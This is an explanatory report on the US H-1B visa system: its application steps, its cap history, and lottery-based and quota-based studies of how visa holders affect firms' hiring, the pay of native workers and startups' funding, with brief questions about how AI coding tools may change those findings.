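# High-Skilled Immigration Policy When AI May Automate the Same Occupations

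## How skilled-worker visas are rationed, and why that helps researchers

High-skilled immigration policy determines which foreign graduates and specialists may work in a country, in which jobs, for how long and in what numbers. Canada and Australia score many applicants on factors such as age, schooling and language, and invite the high scorers. The United States mostly lets employers choose whom to hire and limits how many visas they can have. Under both systems, many of the people admitted work in software, engineering and research, where AI systems now do a growing share of the work.

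Economists have spent about twenty years trying to measure how skilled immigrants affect the firms that hire them, the pay and jobs of people already in the country, and invention. Most of the causal evidence is American and concerns a single visa, the H-1B. Employers want far more H-1Bs than Congress allows, so the government allocates them by lottery, which happens to come close to an experiment. How far to trust the results depends on the details of how the visa works.

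### From job offer to green card

Congress created the H-1B in 1990 as a temporary visa for "specialty occupations", jobs that require highly specialized knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree in the specific field. The employer applies on the worker's behalf. Hiring someone on an H-1B can involve as many as three federal departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025).

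The process starts when the employer files a free form, the labor condition application, with the Department of Labor. The employer promises to pay the foreign worker at least the higher of what it pays similar staff and the "prevailing wage" for that occupation in that area. It also promises not to worsen conditions for other employees, and declares that there is no strike or lockout and that it has given notice of the filing. The prevailing wage has four levels, from entry level to fully competent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevailing Wage Requirements* (2026), the lowest is at about the 17th percentile of local pay for the occupation and the highest at about the 67th, so an employer can obey the rule and still pay a junior hire less than most people in the occupation earn. The department rarely denies an application. In fiscal 2025 it certified 561,505 and denied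 3,921, according to the Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program*. These figures include two small related visas, the H-1B1 and E-3.

Most employers that apply for H-1B visas do not have to promise to look for a US worker first. That duty applies only to past willful violators and to firms that rely heavily on the visa (for a firm with more than 50 workers, this means H-1B workers make up at least 15 percent of its US staff). Even these employers are exempt if every worker they request will earn at least $60,000 or holds a master's degree, so the duty binds under 1 percent of the employers that file. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025), one of the two main studies of the visa lottery, describes the firms that entered as having attested that they could not find qualified US workers, but the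 ordinary form contains no such statement. A long queue for H-1Bs therefore shows that employers want these workers at the wages on offer, but it does not by itself show a shortage.

Next, a cap limits most employers to a combined 85,000 new places a year. Each spring they register the people they want to hire, and when there are more people than places, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles petitions, holds a draw. The draw was purely random until 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) now tilts it toward higher wage levels. An employer whose registration is selected may file a full petition, with proof of the worker's degree and a fee of $960 to $7,380. For most new hires from abroad, the employer must also make a $100,000 payment, which the Congressional Research Service describes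 in *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* (2025). The government has extended that requirement through September 2027, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). A worker who is abroad then needs a visa from a US consulate.

Many winning registrations never produce an H-1B worker. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* counts 1.8 million registrations in the draws for fiscal 2021 to 2024. USCIS drew just under a third of them, employers filed petitions on about two-thirds of those, and one in five of all registrations led to an approved petition. Several companies could register the same person in those years, which is one reason some winning registrations went unused.

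H-1B status lasts three years, and the employer can renew it for three more. Workers with a pending application for permanent residence, the green card, can stay beyond six. In most cases, the employer finally has to search for a US worker at the green card stage, when the foreign worker may already have held the job for years. The Department of Labor's *Permanent Labor Certification (PERM)* sets out the process. The employer obtains an official wage figure, completes the required recruitment steps, and then asks the department to certify that too few US workers are able, willing, qualified and available, and that the hire will not hurt the pay or conditions of similar workers.

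Universities and their affiliated nonprofits, along with nonprofit and government research organizations, can hire H-1B workers at any time of year, and these hires don't count toward the cap. These employers accounted for about 19 percent of first-time approvals in fiscal 2003, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *H-1B Petitions Received and Approved in FY 2003* (2003). The lottery studies therefore contain no university laboratories, which makes them harder to use for predicting effects on science.

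Computer jobs made up 65 percent of the petitions that USCIS approved in fiscal 2023, compared with 10 percent for architecture, engineering and surveying. Their share was 62 percent in the 2025 data that the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle reported. Nearly half of the lottery winners in the Hoover Institution's records had studied computing, and 28 percent of the job titles on their petitions contain the word "software".

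Foreign students can also work for a year after graduating under Optional Practical Training, or for up to three years with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The L-1 visa lets a company transfer a manager or specialist from one of its offices abroad. The O-1 visa is for people who can document extraordinary ability in their field, and it has no annual cap.

### The cap since 1990

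| Fiscal years | Annual cap | Did employers use it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | 65,000 | Only in 1997 and 1998 |
| 1999–2000 | 115,000 | Yes, months before each year ended |
| 2001–2003 | 195,000 | No |
| 2004 | 65,000 | Yes |
| 2005 onward | 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with a US master's or higher degree | Yes, every year |

Congress raised the cap because technology firms kept hitting it. The cap was first reached in 1997, which the official *Report on H-1B Petitions* links to growing demand from that sector. The Congressional Research Service (2003) records that business groups asked for another increase when 115,000 places proved too few. After the dot-com bust, only about 79,000 people counted against the 195,000 places in fiscal 2002, and about 78,000 in 2003. The higher cap then expired, demand recovered, and the limit has held hiring down ever since. Chowdhury (2026) reported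 in *H-1B FY2027* that USCIS had filled all 85,000 places for fiscal 2027 by July 2026, even with the new $100,000 payment in force.

### Why a draw is worth having

Comparing companies that have H-1B workers with companies that don't gives the wrong answer about what those workers do for a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) points out that a small group of very large technology, staffing and business-services firms hires a growing share of these workers, and such firms don't resemble employers in general. A company that has just won a big contract might also apply for ten foreign engineers and hire Americans at the same time, so growth caused by the contract would look like an effect of hiring the engineers. Conversely, if a company that had already decided to cut staff brings in a few visa holders while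 it shrinks, the job losses can look like their effect.

A lottery lets researchers avoid this problem by comparing only firms that applied, since chance decides which applications succeed. On April 2 and 3, 2007, USCIS received 123,480 applications for 65,000 places, so each had about a 53 percent chance. Lucky and unlucky firms should have had, on average, the same contracts, managers and prospects, so any later gap between them comes from the visas. Mahajan and colleagues checked this as far as possible. They found that the luckier firms were not already on a different path before 2007, and that the gap began to open mostly in the last quarter of that year, when the winning workers could legally start.

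USCIS mailed the losing applications back and kept no record of them, so the researchers had to infer who lost from the labor condition applications that firms had filed that spring. Those forms are free and don't oblige a firm to apply for a visa, so firms file more than they use. After several rounds of pruning, the researchers still counted 182,951 lottery entries, far above the true 123,480. They then dropped firms whose number of wins was too unlikely. For instance, a firm with seven inferred entries would have no wins less than 1 percent of the time, so a firm with that record probably never submitted all seven. USCIS did keep records of the losers in the 2020 draw, which the researchers used to check their method, and the main results held up.

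The lottery studies also cover different kinds of firms. The other main study, by the economists Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, used the draws for fiscal 2006 and 2007, when the cap filled slowly and USCIS drew lots only among applications that arrived on the final day. That left about 2,750 firms, which were larger than the usual H-1B employer and mostly already had visas for the year. The draw held in April 2007, for fiscal 2008, covered some 20,000 firms, more than half of which applied for just one worker. An extra visa may affect a company that already has several differently from a company that has none. In addition, a firm that loses can sometimes hire the same person on another visa, and nowadays a graduate on student work permission can enter the draw again the next spring. A lottery study therefore measures the effect of winning, which is smaller than the effect of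 having the worker.

A lottery study also compares applicants only with each other. Mahajan and colleagues state that their design cannot show the overall effect of immigration policy on the country. To estimate that, researchers use sudden changes in the quota. In *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy*, Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2026) used the cap's rise from 65,000 to 195,000 and its return to 65,000. From fiscal 1999 to 2003, Congress authorized 490,000 more places than the old cap would have allowed, and these were spread unevenly across industries. Computer systems design alone took between 22 and 53 percent of H-1Bs throughout the period they studied. Abramitzky and colleagues multiplied the 490,000 by each industry's share of visas and divided by the number of people who worked in the industry. An industry with a tenth of the visas and a million workers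 would score 4.9, or about five extra foreign workers per hundred. They then tested whether incomes changed differently where the score was high.

The cap increase was not random like the lottery, though, because Congress raised the cap in response to a computing boom, and the industries that wanted H-1Bs were already growing faster than others. The quota study therefore uses synthetic control, which compares each exposed industry with a weighted blend of other industries whose incomes had followed the same path up to 2000. In a test where there was no real effect to find, this method removed about half of the bias in an ordinary before-and-after comparison. The quota evidence covers much more than the lottery evidence but deserves somewhat less confidence.

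### One software team

A hypothetical company employs four developers born in the United States ("natives" in this literature), a designer and two salespeople. It wins a visa and hires a fifth developer, who is from India.

The newcomer is a *substitute* for a native developer who writes the same kind of code, so having more of one lowers demand for the other. The newcomer is also a *complement* to the salespeople, because improving the product gives them more to sell and makes each of them more valuable to the firm. One person can be both at once, taking routine work from a junior colleague while freeing a senior one for design.

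Economists measure how closely two kinds of worker substitute for each other with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the mix of the two when their relative pay changes by one percent. It is zero if employers use them in fixed proportions whatever their pay, and infinite if they are interchangeable. Mahajan and colleagues used their lottery results and a model of the firm to estimate an elasticity of 4.3 between immigrant and native graduates. This means that if immigrants' pay rose one percent relative to natives' pay, firms would employ about 4.3 percent fewer immigrants per native, which makes the two groups fairly close substitutes. The native developer may still not lose out, because a team that ships a better product may win enough business to need all five.

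The *economy-wide effect* is the net effect after everyone else has adjusted. Suppose a lottery winner's better product takes customers from a rival across town, which then lays off two developers. Comparing individual firms would capture the winner's growth but not the layoffs. If the rival had lost the same lottery, the comparison would count its shrinkage as part of the winner's gain. It would also leave out the savings of a hospital that buys the software. Comparing cities doesn't fully solve this, because cheaper software reaches every city alike. Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that such comparisons miss roughly 40 percent of the total effect.

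The lottery studies follow firms to 2011 and, for the later draw, to 2022, and the quota study's income data stop in 2019. People wrote the software in those years, so the 4.3 figure and the salespeople's gains describe teams without an AI system that writes code. On a team that has one, another developer might add little, or might be worth a great deal as the person who directs and checks the AI's work. NFAP's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group National Foundation for American Policy, argues that the big technology companies hire visa workers to complement their AI spending, which it puts at nearly $700 billion this year for four of them. That may be right, but a fast-growing company spends more on everything, so hiring engineers while buying data centers doesn't show that the two are complements, just as growth at firms with visas doesn't show that the visas caused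 it. It is still unclear which of the older findings will hold when AI can do the developer's job, and which will shrink or change sign.

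## What a firm does when it wins or loses a visa lottery

The two teams that have studied the visa lottery most closely disagree about whether winning a visa increases a firm's total staff. One found that winning firms had slightly fewer employees than they would have had otherwise, and the other found that they had nearly one more. Their findings are much closer on native graduates, who mostly do not lose their jobs at winning firms.

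### One more visa in 2005 and 2006

In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2021), Doran, Gelber and Isen matched the government's list of winning and losing applications to tax records. US firms report their headcount to the Internal Revenue Service every quarter and their payroll and profit every year, so the researchers could track the same 2,750 firms before and after the draws.

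USCIS held four separate draws in those two years, because the ordinary cap and the extra cap for people with US master's degrees filled on different days. About 4 percent of entries won the ordinary draw in August 2005, and 98 percent won the one in May 2006. Firms couldn't plan for these odds, because USCIS had not announced that it would draw lots and nobody knew in advance which day each cap would fill.

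Doran and colleagues measured a firm's luck as its wins minus the number expected from the odds. A plain count of wins would mislead, because firms that want many foreign workers enter more applications and so win more. A firm with two entries at 55 percent odds should expect 1.1 wins. If both entries won, it had 0.9 more wins than expected, and if both lost, it had 1.1 fewer.

At firms with ten or fewer employees, winning one visa in the lottery reduced the number of other workers by about 1.5 in the visa's first year (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 2.2). The estimate was 1.4 for firms with up to 30 employees and 2.1 for all firms. Because the visa holder adds one person, a reduction of 1.5 means that total staff fell by half a person. But all three confidence intervals include a reduction of exactly one, so the data also fit a plain swap, in which the foreign worker takes a job that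 someone else would have had and the firm stays the same size. Doran and colleagues suggest reasons why one visa holder might displace more than one worker, such as longer hours from people who need their employer's help to get a green card. They may be right, but a swap fits the estimates about as well and doesn't require such an explanation.

Doran and colleagues found no meaningful rise in patents, and some signs that the visas saved firms money. At firms with ten or fewer employees, payroll per employee fell by about $4,900 a year. At firms with up to 30 employees, profit rose by about $11,500 a year, though the interval runs from about $200 to $22,700. They read this as a sign that H-1B workers cost less than the people they replace and that the firm keeps the difference. They rightly call these results more speculative than the employment ones. Payroll per employee didn't change across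 firms of all sizes, and it didn't clearly change when they compared firms that applied on the last day with firms that had applied shortly before it.

The tax records don't show where a worker was born, so the researchers inferred it from either the citizenship most recently on file with the Social Security Administration or the Social Security number itself. In those years the number showed roughly when a person had applied for it, and people who apply as adults are mostly immigrants. By either measure, the number of citizens or natives at the firm barely changed after a win, and across all firms the data rule out a loss of one such worker per visa. If the visa holder had simply been added to the existing staff, the number of non-citizens should have risen by one. The estimated changes are around zero or below, and their intervals exclude one. Both measures are rough, and the citizenship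 measure is further distorted because some visa holders later became citizens. But the people who lost out seem to have been largely other immigrants.

### The 2007 draw

Mahajan and colleagues had worse records of who lost (see the previous section) but much better records of who worked where. They used Census Bureau files on the birthplace, education and pay of each worker in 25 states. The 20,000 firms they studied employed 16 million people in 2006, about 13 percent of the private workforce outside farming. They compared firms that won different shares of their applications, before and after the draw, adjusting for industry and size.

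They estimate that one more win added 0.83 workers to the firm in total. That breaks down as follows:

| Group | Extra workers per win | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant graduates | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Native graduates | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.29 |
| Workers without a degree | 0.44 | −0.2 to 1.1 |
| Total | 0.83 | −0.05 to 1.7 |

The total is the most quoted number in the table but one of the less certain, since its interval just touches zero. The estimate for native graduates is more precise. The best guess is a small gain, and the lower end of the interval would mean that a firm loses about one native graduate for every eleven visas it wins.

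A visa lets a firm hire one foreign graduate, but winning one raised the number of foreign graduates at the firm by only 0.29, partly because losing firms found people by other routes. Canadians and Mexicans can work in the United States on the TN visa, which was created under the North American trade agreement and has no lottery. After the draw, winning firms employed more young Indian graduates than losing firms did, and fewer young Canadians and Mexicans. Some workers who won visas may also have taken jobs in other countries, and some firms may have let other immigrants go. Mahajan and colleagues can't tell how much each of these matters.

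Almost all of the employment gain from winning comes from very small firms. Those with ten or fewer employees added one worker per win, including 0.46 immigrant graduates and 0.18 native graduates. Firms with between 10 and 100 employees added 0.2 workers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates for firms with more than 100 employees are close to zero. A large firm that enters a hundred applications wins about half of them, with little variation due to luck, so the effect of winning is hard to estimate. Larger firms also seem to have had more alternatives when they lost.

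Winning helped some firms stay in business. A firm that won all its applications was 2.5 percentage points more likely to be operating in a given later year than a firm that lost them all. Revenue and payroll were both more than 20 percent higher at the winners. These averages don't measure how much the typical winner grew, because the calculation counts closed firms as having zero revenue, and a few firms that avoid closing can raise the average a good deal. Among firms still operating, revenue per worker was about 2 percent higher and average pay about 1 percent higher, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

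Firms that already paid well gained more. A firm with average pay grew by about 6 percent if it won every visa it entered the lottery for. A firm whose pay was a standard deviation above average grew by about 11 percentage points more, and also hired more native graduates. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that such firms need skills they can't easily find at home. Well-paying firms may also have had more customers waiting, so an extra engineer increased their sales more quickly.

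To check the 2007 results, the researchers compared about 33,000 firms in the 2020 draws, for which USCIS kept a record of every registration. Winning firms were 1.6 percentage points more likely to survive, their revenue and payroll rose by about as much as in 2007, and their employment of native graduates didn't change detectably. Their employment of immigrant graduates rose again, but by less than in 2007, perhaps because by 2020 firms expected a lottery and had fallback plans. The check covers barely two years after the draw, but in a very different economy. Workers hired through the 2007 lottery started just before the Great Recession, and those hired through the 2020 lottery started as the labor market was recovering from the pandemic.

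### The people who already worked there

A firm's headcount of native graduates can stay level while individual workers do well or badly. Mahajan and colleagues followed the pay through 2011 of everyone who worked in 2006 at a lottery firm with no more than about 100 employees, even if they later left. "Young" here means 40 or under, and the pay change is for workers at a firm that won every application relative to those at one that lost them all.

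| Staff in 2006 | Share of staff | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 56% | +3.1% |
| Graduates over 40 | 24% | +1.3% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Young immigrant graduates, under three years at the firm | 7% | +5.0% |
| Young native graduates, under three years at the firm | 5% | +4.1% (borderline) |
| Young native graduates, longer at the firm | 4% | −5.4% |
| Young immigrant graduates, longer at the firm | 3% | −1.5% (not clearly different from zero) |

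About two-thirds of the staff were in groups whose pay rose by 3 to 5 percent. Pay fell for native graduates who were fairly young but had been at the firm for a few years. They were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to stay at the firm, so some of their lost pay may come from changing jobs.

One guess about the pay loss is that a foreign engineer with several years' experience does the work of an established developer and needs help from a new one. New developers may then learn from the visa holder or move up when an older colleague leaves. Mahajan and colleagues suggest both ideas but can't test either, because the Census files don't record occupations. The pay loss could also be due to chance. With six groups, a result this strong would turn up in at least one of them about one time in seven even if visas had no effect on pay. The higher rate of leaving in the same group makes chance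 a less likely explanation.

### Where the elasticity of 4.3 comes from

Hiring another foreign graduate can reduce or increase the work available to native graduates at the firm, depending on how easily the firm can substitute one group for the other and how much more customers buy when its prices fall.

Mahajan and colleagues put this into a formula for the percentage change in native graduates when a firm has one percent more immigrant graduates:

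change in natives = *s*ᵢ*X* ÷ [(*ε* − 1)(1 − *s*ₗ)(1 − *δ*) − *s*ₙ*X*], where *X* = (*ε* − *σ*) − *δ*(*ε* − 1)

Here *σ*, the unknown, is the elasticity of substitution between immigrant and native graduates. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, is 2.92, a figure from earlier research, so a one percent price cut raises the quantity sold by 2.92 percent. The pay of immigrant graduates, native graduates and other workers takes up 17, 25 and 24 percent of revenue (*s*ᵢ, *s*ₙ and *s*ₗ), and *δ*, the weight in production of workers without degrees, is 0.36. With these values, *X* is zero when *σ* is about 2.2. Hiring an immigrant leads the firm to hire more natives if *σ* is below that value and fewer if it is above.

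The researchers looked at graduates aged 25 to 40 with under three years at the firm, the group most like H-1B workers. At firms that won every visa they entered the lottery for, the number of immigrants in this group rose by 6.4 percent and the number of natives fell by 1.5 percent. The number of natives therefore fell by a little under a quarter of a percent for each 1 percent rise in immigrants. Putting that figure on the left-hand side of the formula gives a *σ* of 4.3.

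The estimate of 4.3 for *σ* is imprecise. The 1.5 percent fall has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the true change could easily be zero, in which case *σ* would be 2.2 and an extra immigrant would not change native hiring. If the true fall were one standard error larger, at 3.2 percent, *σ* would be above 12, and immigrants and natives would be close to interchangeable. The lottery evidence alone therefore only weakly supports calling them "fairly close substitutes", though other researchers with similar models have found similar values. Mahajan and colleagues also expect they would find a higher figure for computer scientists alone if they had data on occupations. Since most H-1B workers do computer jobs, 4.3 is probably too low for the native developers who compete with them most directly.

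### Why the two studies disagree

In the comparison below, the figures for total staff are the crowd-out estimates from 2005 and 2006 with the visa holder added back.

| | Doran and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | Last-day applications, 2005 and 2006 | Whole ordinary cap, 2007 |
| Firms | 2,750 | About 20,000 (13,500 with worker records) |
| How they know who lost | Government records | Inferred from labor condition applications |
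| Total staff per visa, all firms | −1.1 (−2.7 to 0.6) | +0.8 (0 to 1.7) |
| Total staff per visa, ten or fewer employees | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.1) | +1.0 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| Natives | Citizens: 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | Native graduates: +0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) |

Firm size can't explain the gap, because it is there among the smallest firms too, where the two intervals don't even overlap.

Mahajan and colleagues think the main reason is how much each draw mattered to the firms in it. By August 2005 firms had been able to apply since April, and 63 percent of those in the ordinary draw already had at least one approval that year. The average was nearly 19. For firms with approvals, the draw decided only whether they got one more. In 2007 the whole cap went into the draw, so a small firm that lost got nobody. A firm's first foreign engineer might plausibly let it take on new work, while its twentieth might replace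 someone it would otherwise have hired.

The earlier data only partly support this. Doran and colleagues looked separately at firms that had applied only on the last day, which had no other new H-1B workers from that year's cap. These firms had more at stake, and those with ten or fewer employees did displace fewer workers than firms that had also applied earlier, but they still displaced about one per visa (1.0, compared with 1.8).

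Another possibility is that last-day applicants wanted their workers less. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021) argue this in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, a study of startups. They reason that a firm would have applied months before the cap filled if the worker mattered. They also note that the ordinary draw of 2005 awarded only about 150 visas. Their suspicion is reasonable, but last-day applicants don't look less committed. Doran and colleagues found that these firms had patented more than earlier applicants, offered salaries about 4 percent higher and were no more likely to be growing slowly.

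How each team identified a win also affects the results. When Doran and colleagues analyzed the 2007 lottery, using a simpler count of inferred applications, crowd-out fell to 0.64 workers, so a win added about 0.36 people to the firm. This closes about three-quarters of the gap between the two teams' estimates across all firms and about half of it among the smallest. The rest must come from method, since both teams were then studying the same lottery. One difference is that Mahajan and colleagues did much more to remove forms that never became applications.

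Even so, their cleaned sample has a win rate of 41 percent when the true odds were 53. This implies that around one in six of the remaining entries was either never in the draw or was a win that their matching missed. Such errors could overstate the benefit of the visas. A struggling firm might file the free form in March, run short of money and never send the petition in April. It would then count as a loser, and if it closed a year later, losing the lottery would seem to be the cause. The researchers checked for this bias and found no difference in employment growth between eventual winners and losers in the spring of 2007. The 2020 draw is better evidence because they knew exactly who had lost, and the survival effect was still there. It was smaller, at 1.6 points against 2.5, which might reflect some of this bias in the 2007 figure or simply a different period.

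The teams also treated extreme firms differently. A few companies in any such sample hire thousands of people for reasons unrelated to one visa, and they can distort an average. Doran and colleagues therefore used the median firm for their main results. When they averaged across all firms, the interval ran from −66 to +41 workers, even after they had capped the extreme values. The figure of 0.83 is an average, measured relative to each firm's starting size. If a visa let one firm in twenty hire twenty more people and did nothing for the others, the average would rise by one and the median wouldn't change. Doran and colleagues tested whether winners were more likely to make very large jumps in size and found that they weren't, though a rare effect would be easy to miss in a sample that small.

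On balance, the 2007 results are the better guide to what happens when more firms get access to foreign graduates. They cover seven times as many firms and the whole ordinary cap, and exact records from 2020 show the same pattern. The estimate from 2005 and 2006 is probably closer to the truth for a firm that already has plenty of visa workers and wants another. Neither 1.5 workers displaced nor 0.83 added should go into a forecast unadjusted. A safer conclusion is that a visa makes a small firm somewhat more likely to survive, displaces few if any of its native graduates, and tends to displace other immigrants when it displaces anyone.

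### Startups

The firms in the 2007 draw ranged from small consultancies to multinationals. Dimmock and colleagues looked only at young companies, most of them in technology, that had already raised money from investors. Using Crunchbase, a database of startups, they found 1,866 such companies that applied for H-1B workers in one of four years when a lottery allocated all the visas under the cap (fiscal 2008, 2009, 2014 and 2015). More than half applied for only one worker.

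Among startups that lost every application, 41 percent raised new funding in the next three years, compared with 49 percent of those that won every application. A rise of one standard deviation in the win rate made new funding 4.4 percentage points more likely, on a base of 45 percent. It also made a successful exit, meaning a stock market listing or a sale for at least $25 million, 1.4 points more likely, on a base of 10 percent. The evidence on exits is weaker and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

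They then asked whether these firms had simply found cheap labor, which is how Doran and colleagues were inclined to read their own results. If so, the benefit should be largest where the offered salary was close to the prevailing wage, the legal minimum. Instead, the effect on funding was about five times as large at startups that offered high salaries relative to the prevailing wage, and close to zero at the others. This counts against cheap labor as the explanation for startups. But the lottery didn't randomly assign which firms paid well, and a startup that can afford high salaries may be better placed to use any new engineer. The study also has no employment data, so it can't show whether funded startups hired more natives.

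Dimmock and colleagues also had to use labor condition applications to infer who lost. They tested their rules on 2017 forms, which state whether the job is new, and 91 percent of the forms they kept were for new hires. Their average win rate of 55 percent is close to the official 56.6 percent, which suggests that their sample has fewer cases wrongly counted as losses than the 2007 one.

### A lottery for low-skilled workers

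The United States also rations the H-2B, a visa for temporary non-farm jobs that don't need a degree, such as landscaping and hotel work. The economists Michael Clemens and Ethan Lewis studied a lottery for it in *The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers* (2026). According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, their evidence indicates that more of these visas would raise production, investment and profits at American firms without reducing American employment. This implies that firms that lost the lottery produced and invested less than if they had won, and didn't make up the difference by hiring Americans. Related research found that losing firms were more likely to close.

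This is close to what happened to small firms in 2007 and far from a one-for-one replacement. Firms that lose an H-1B worker can often hire someone else, such as a Canadian engineer or a recent graduate on student work permission, while a landscaping company in April has fewer options.

### What a draw between firms can't settle

Researchers can learn least from the lottery about the employers that hire the most H-1B workers. Three-quarters of the firms in the 2007 draw had fewer than 100 employees, and the measurable effects come from them. A technology giant or an outsourcing company with thousands of applications wins close to its expected share every year, so researchers can't compare lucky and unlucky firms of this kind. Estimating how one more visa, or a thousand more, affects such a company largely requires other methods.

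Losing the lottery disrupts a firm less than a change in the law would. One unlucky firm can replace its missing engineer with someone on a TN visa or a student permit because most other firms aren't looking for the same person at the time. If Congress halved the cap, all the losing firms would compete for the same few people. The small gap in immigrant hiring between winners and losers, 0.29 of a person, would then understate how many foreign graduates the firms had lost as a group.

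The headcount results also don't show what became of the workers a winning firm didn't hire. A developer who would have joined the firm may have found a job at another one, taken worse work, or left the country. Doran and colleagues make this point about their own results. If the people whom visa holders displace find jobs elsewhere, total employment can rise even though each winning firm stays the same size.

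## Effects on wages and jobs across the economy

Studies of the visa lottery miss the wider effects, so economists have also tracked industries and cities through changes in the visa cap and simulated an economy with fewer visas. They mostly agree that natives who do the same work as the newcomers tend to lose, while people in other jobs and buyers of what the newcomers produce tend to gain. They disagree widely about the amounts, partly because the dot-com boom raised both pay and demand for visas in the same industries at once.

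### Incomes in the industries that got the visas

Abramitzky and colleagues score each industry's exposure as the number of extra foreign workers the higher cap allowed per hundred existing workers. The scores are very uneven across the 206 industries. The median is 0.08, or less than one extra worker per thousand, and nine in ten industries score about 0.5 or below. Computer systems design, the industry of software contractors and data-processing firms, scores 12.9.

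The exposure scores count all the visas Congress authorized, but employers left nearly half of the additional visas unused after the dot-com bust. A one percent increase in workers who actually arrived should therefore have roughly double the effect of one point of exposure, provided the bust didn't change which industries used the visas.

Because exposed industries grew faster, the researchers compared each one with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of industries with a similar share of graduates, chosen to match its incomes in the 1980, 1990 and 2000 censuses. They then tested whether a larger gap in exposure between an industry and its control went with a larger gap in income after 2000. For native graduates in computer systems design, 43 percent of the control is catalog and mail-order houses, the category that includes Amazon.

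The table shows the change in income in 2010–2019 for each point of exposure, in log points, which are close to percentages. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. "Earlier immigrants" arrived before 1998. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be zero.

| Workers | Share of workforce | Change in income | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native graduates, not in STEM jobs | 22.3% | +1.16 | 0.34 |
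| Native graduates, STEM jobs | 2.5% | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Natives without a degree, not in STEM jobs | 61.2% | +0.78 | 1.10 |
| Natives without a degree, STEM jobs | 1.8% | +0.57 | 0.10 |
| Earlier immigrant graduates, not in STEM jobs | 2.8% | +1.49 | 0.54 |
| Earlier immigrant graduates, STEM jobs | 0.7% | +0.03 | 0.25 |
| Earlier immigrants without a degree, not in STEM jobs | 8.5% | +1.94 | 0.34 |
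| Earlier immigrants without a degree, STEM jobs | 0.2% | +0.96 | 0.30 |

Most H-1B workers take technical jobs, so they compete most directly with native STEM graduates, whose pay fell slightly or stayed level. Pay rose about 1.2 percent per point for graduates in the same industries who work in sales, management or accounting. Abramitzky and colleagues conclude that H-1B workers complement these coworkers.

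The evidence is weakest for natives without a degree who work outside STEM, the largest group at 61 percent of the workforce. The estimate for them is too imprecise to show whether they gained. Among natives, the evidence of gains therefore comes mainly from graduates outside STEM, who make up less than a quarter of workers.

Multiplying 1.16 by computer systems design's score of 12.9 gives an extrapolated gain of about 15 percent for native graduates in that industry's non-technical jobs. When the researchers compared the industry directly with a blend of comparison industries, they found gains of 5 to 14 log points (about 5 to 15 percent), depending on the method. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the analysis for each comparison industry as if it had received the visas, and found gaps at least as large 13 to 57 percent of the time. Tests of a single industry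 are rarely decisive, so this doesn't refute the gain, but 15 percent is at the top of the range the evidence supports.

The effects on employment are less clear, and they change with the method. For each point of exposure, the number of immigrants in an industry's STEM jobs rose by about 4 percent and the number of natives fell by 0.9 percent (standard error 0.8). Abramitzky and colleagues call native STEM employment flat, which is fair for an industry with a low exposure score. But at the score of computer systems design, the industry that took the most visas, the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 percent in native STEM employment to a rise of about 9 percent.

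### Could the dot-com boom explain the gains?

Abramitzky and colleagues argue that the technology boom alone, without extra visas, doesn't explain why software firms raised pay, because a boom should have raised the pay of technical staff most, and non-technical staff gained instead. They also considered whether technical workers' pay stayed level because they could move easily between industries. If so, the booming industries should have drawn in native engineers from elsewhere, but the additional technical workers were mostly new immigrants.

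This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out the boom as an explanation. If demand for programmers jumped and firms met it by hiring abroad, immigrants would fill the new jobs, programmers' pay would stay level, and the raises would go to salespeople and managers, who faced little competition from visa holders. This matches the data. The visas would still have helped the industry expand, but the boom would have caused much of the rise in pay.

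The result therefore depends on how well the matching removes the effect of the boom. In the test mentioned in the first section, matching removed about half of the bias, but that test used annual payroll records with at least six years of history. With only two years, it removed 12 percent. The income data cover only three years before the visas arrived (1980, 1990 and 2000), and the last was at the height of the boom. Abramitzky and colleagues therefore reran the analysis using different combinations of these years. Native graduates outside STEM gained 0.66 log points when matching used 1980 and 1990, 1.03 when it used 1990 and 2000, and the 1.16 in the table when it used all three. They expect the first version to fit worst because these industries changed so much in the 1990s. This group gained in every version, but a cautious forecaster would use a range of about 0.7 to 1.2 log points.

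### Customers gained and suppliers didn't

More foreign engineers could make software cheaper either by getting more done or by accepting lower pay. The difference matters for policy because higher productivity makes the country richer, while lower pay mostly moves money from workers to employers and customers. Abramitzky and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by studying the industries on either side.

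Suppose an insurer buys claims software from a contractor, which in turn buys telephone service. If the contractor's engineers work faster, its price falls and the insurer benefits. The effect on the telephone company depends on how customers respond to the lower price. The researchers assume that buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each industry's products, so when software gets 10 percent cheaper, they buy about 11 percent more and their total bill stays the same. The contractor's revenue and telephone bill therefore don't change.

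If the engineers are no faster but cost less, the price still falls and the insurer still benefits, so customers can gain in either case. But lower labor costs also give the contractor a reason to change its mix of staff and purchases. It might have its own staff do work it used to buy from suppliers, which would reduce the suppliers' sales, or buy more equipment and services for a larger staff, which would increase those sales.

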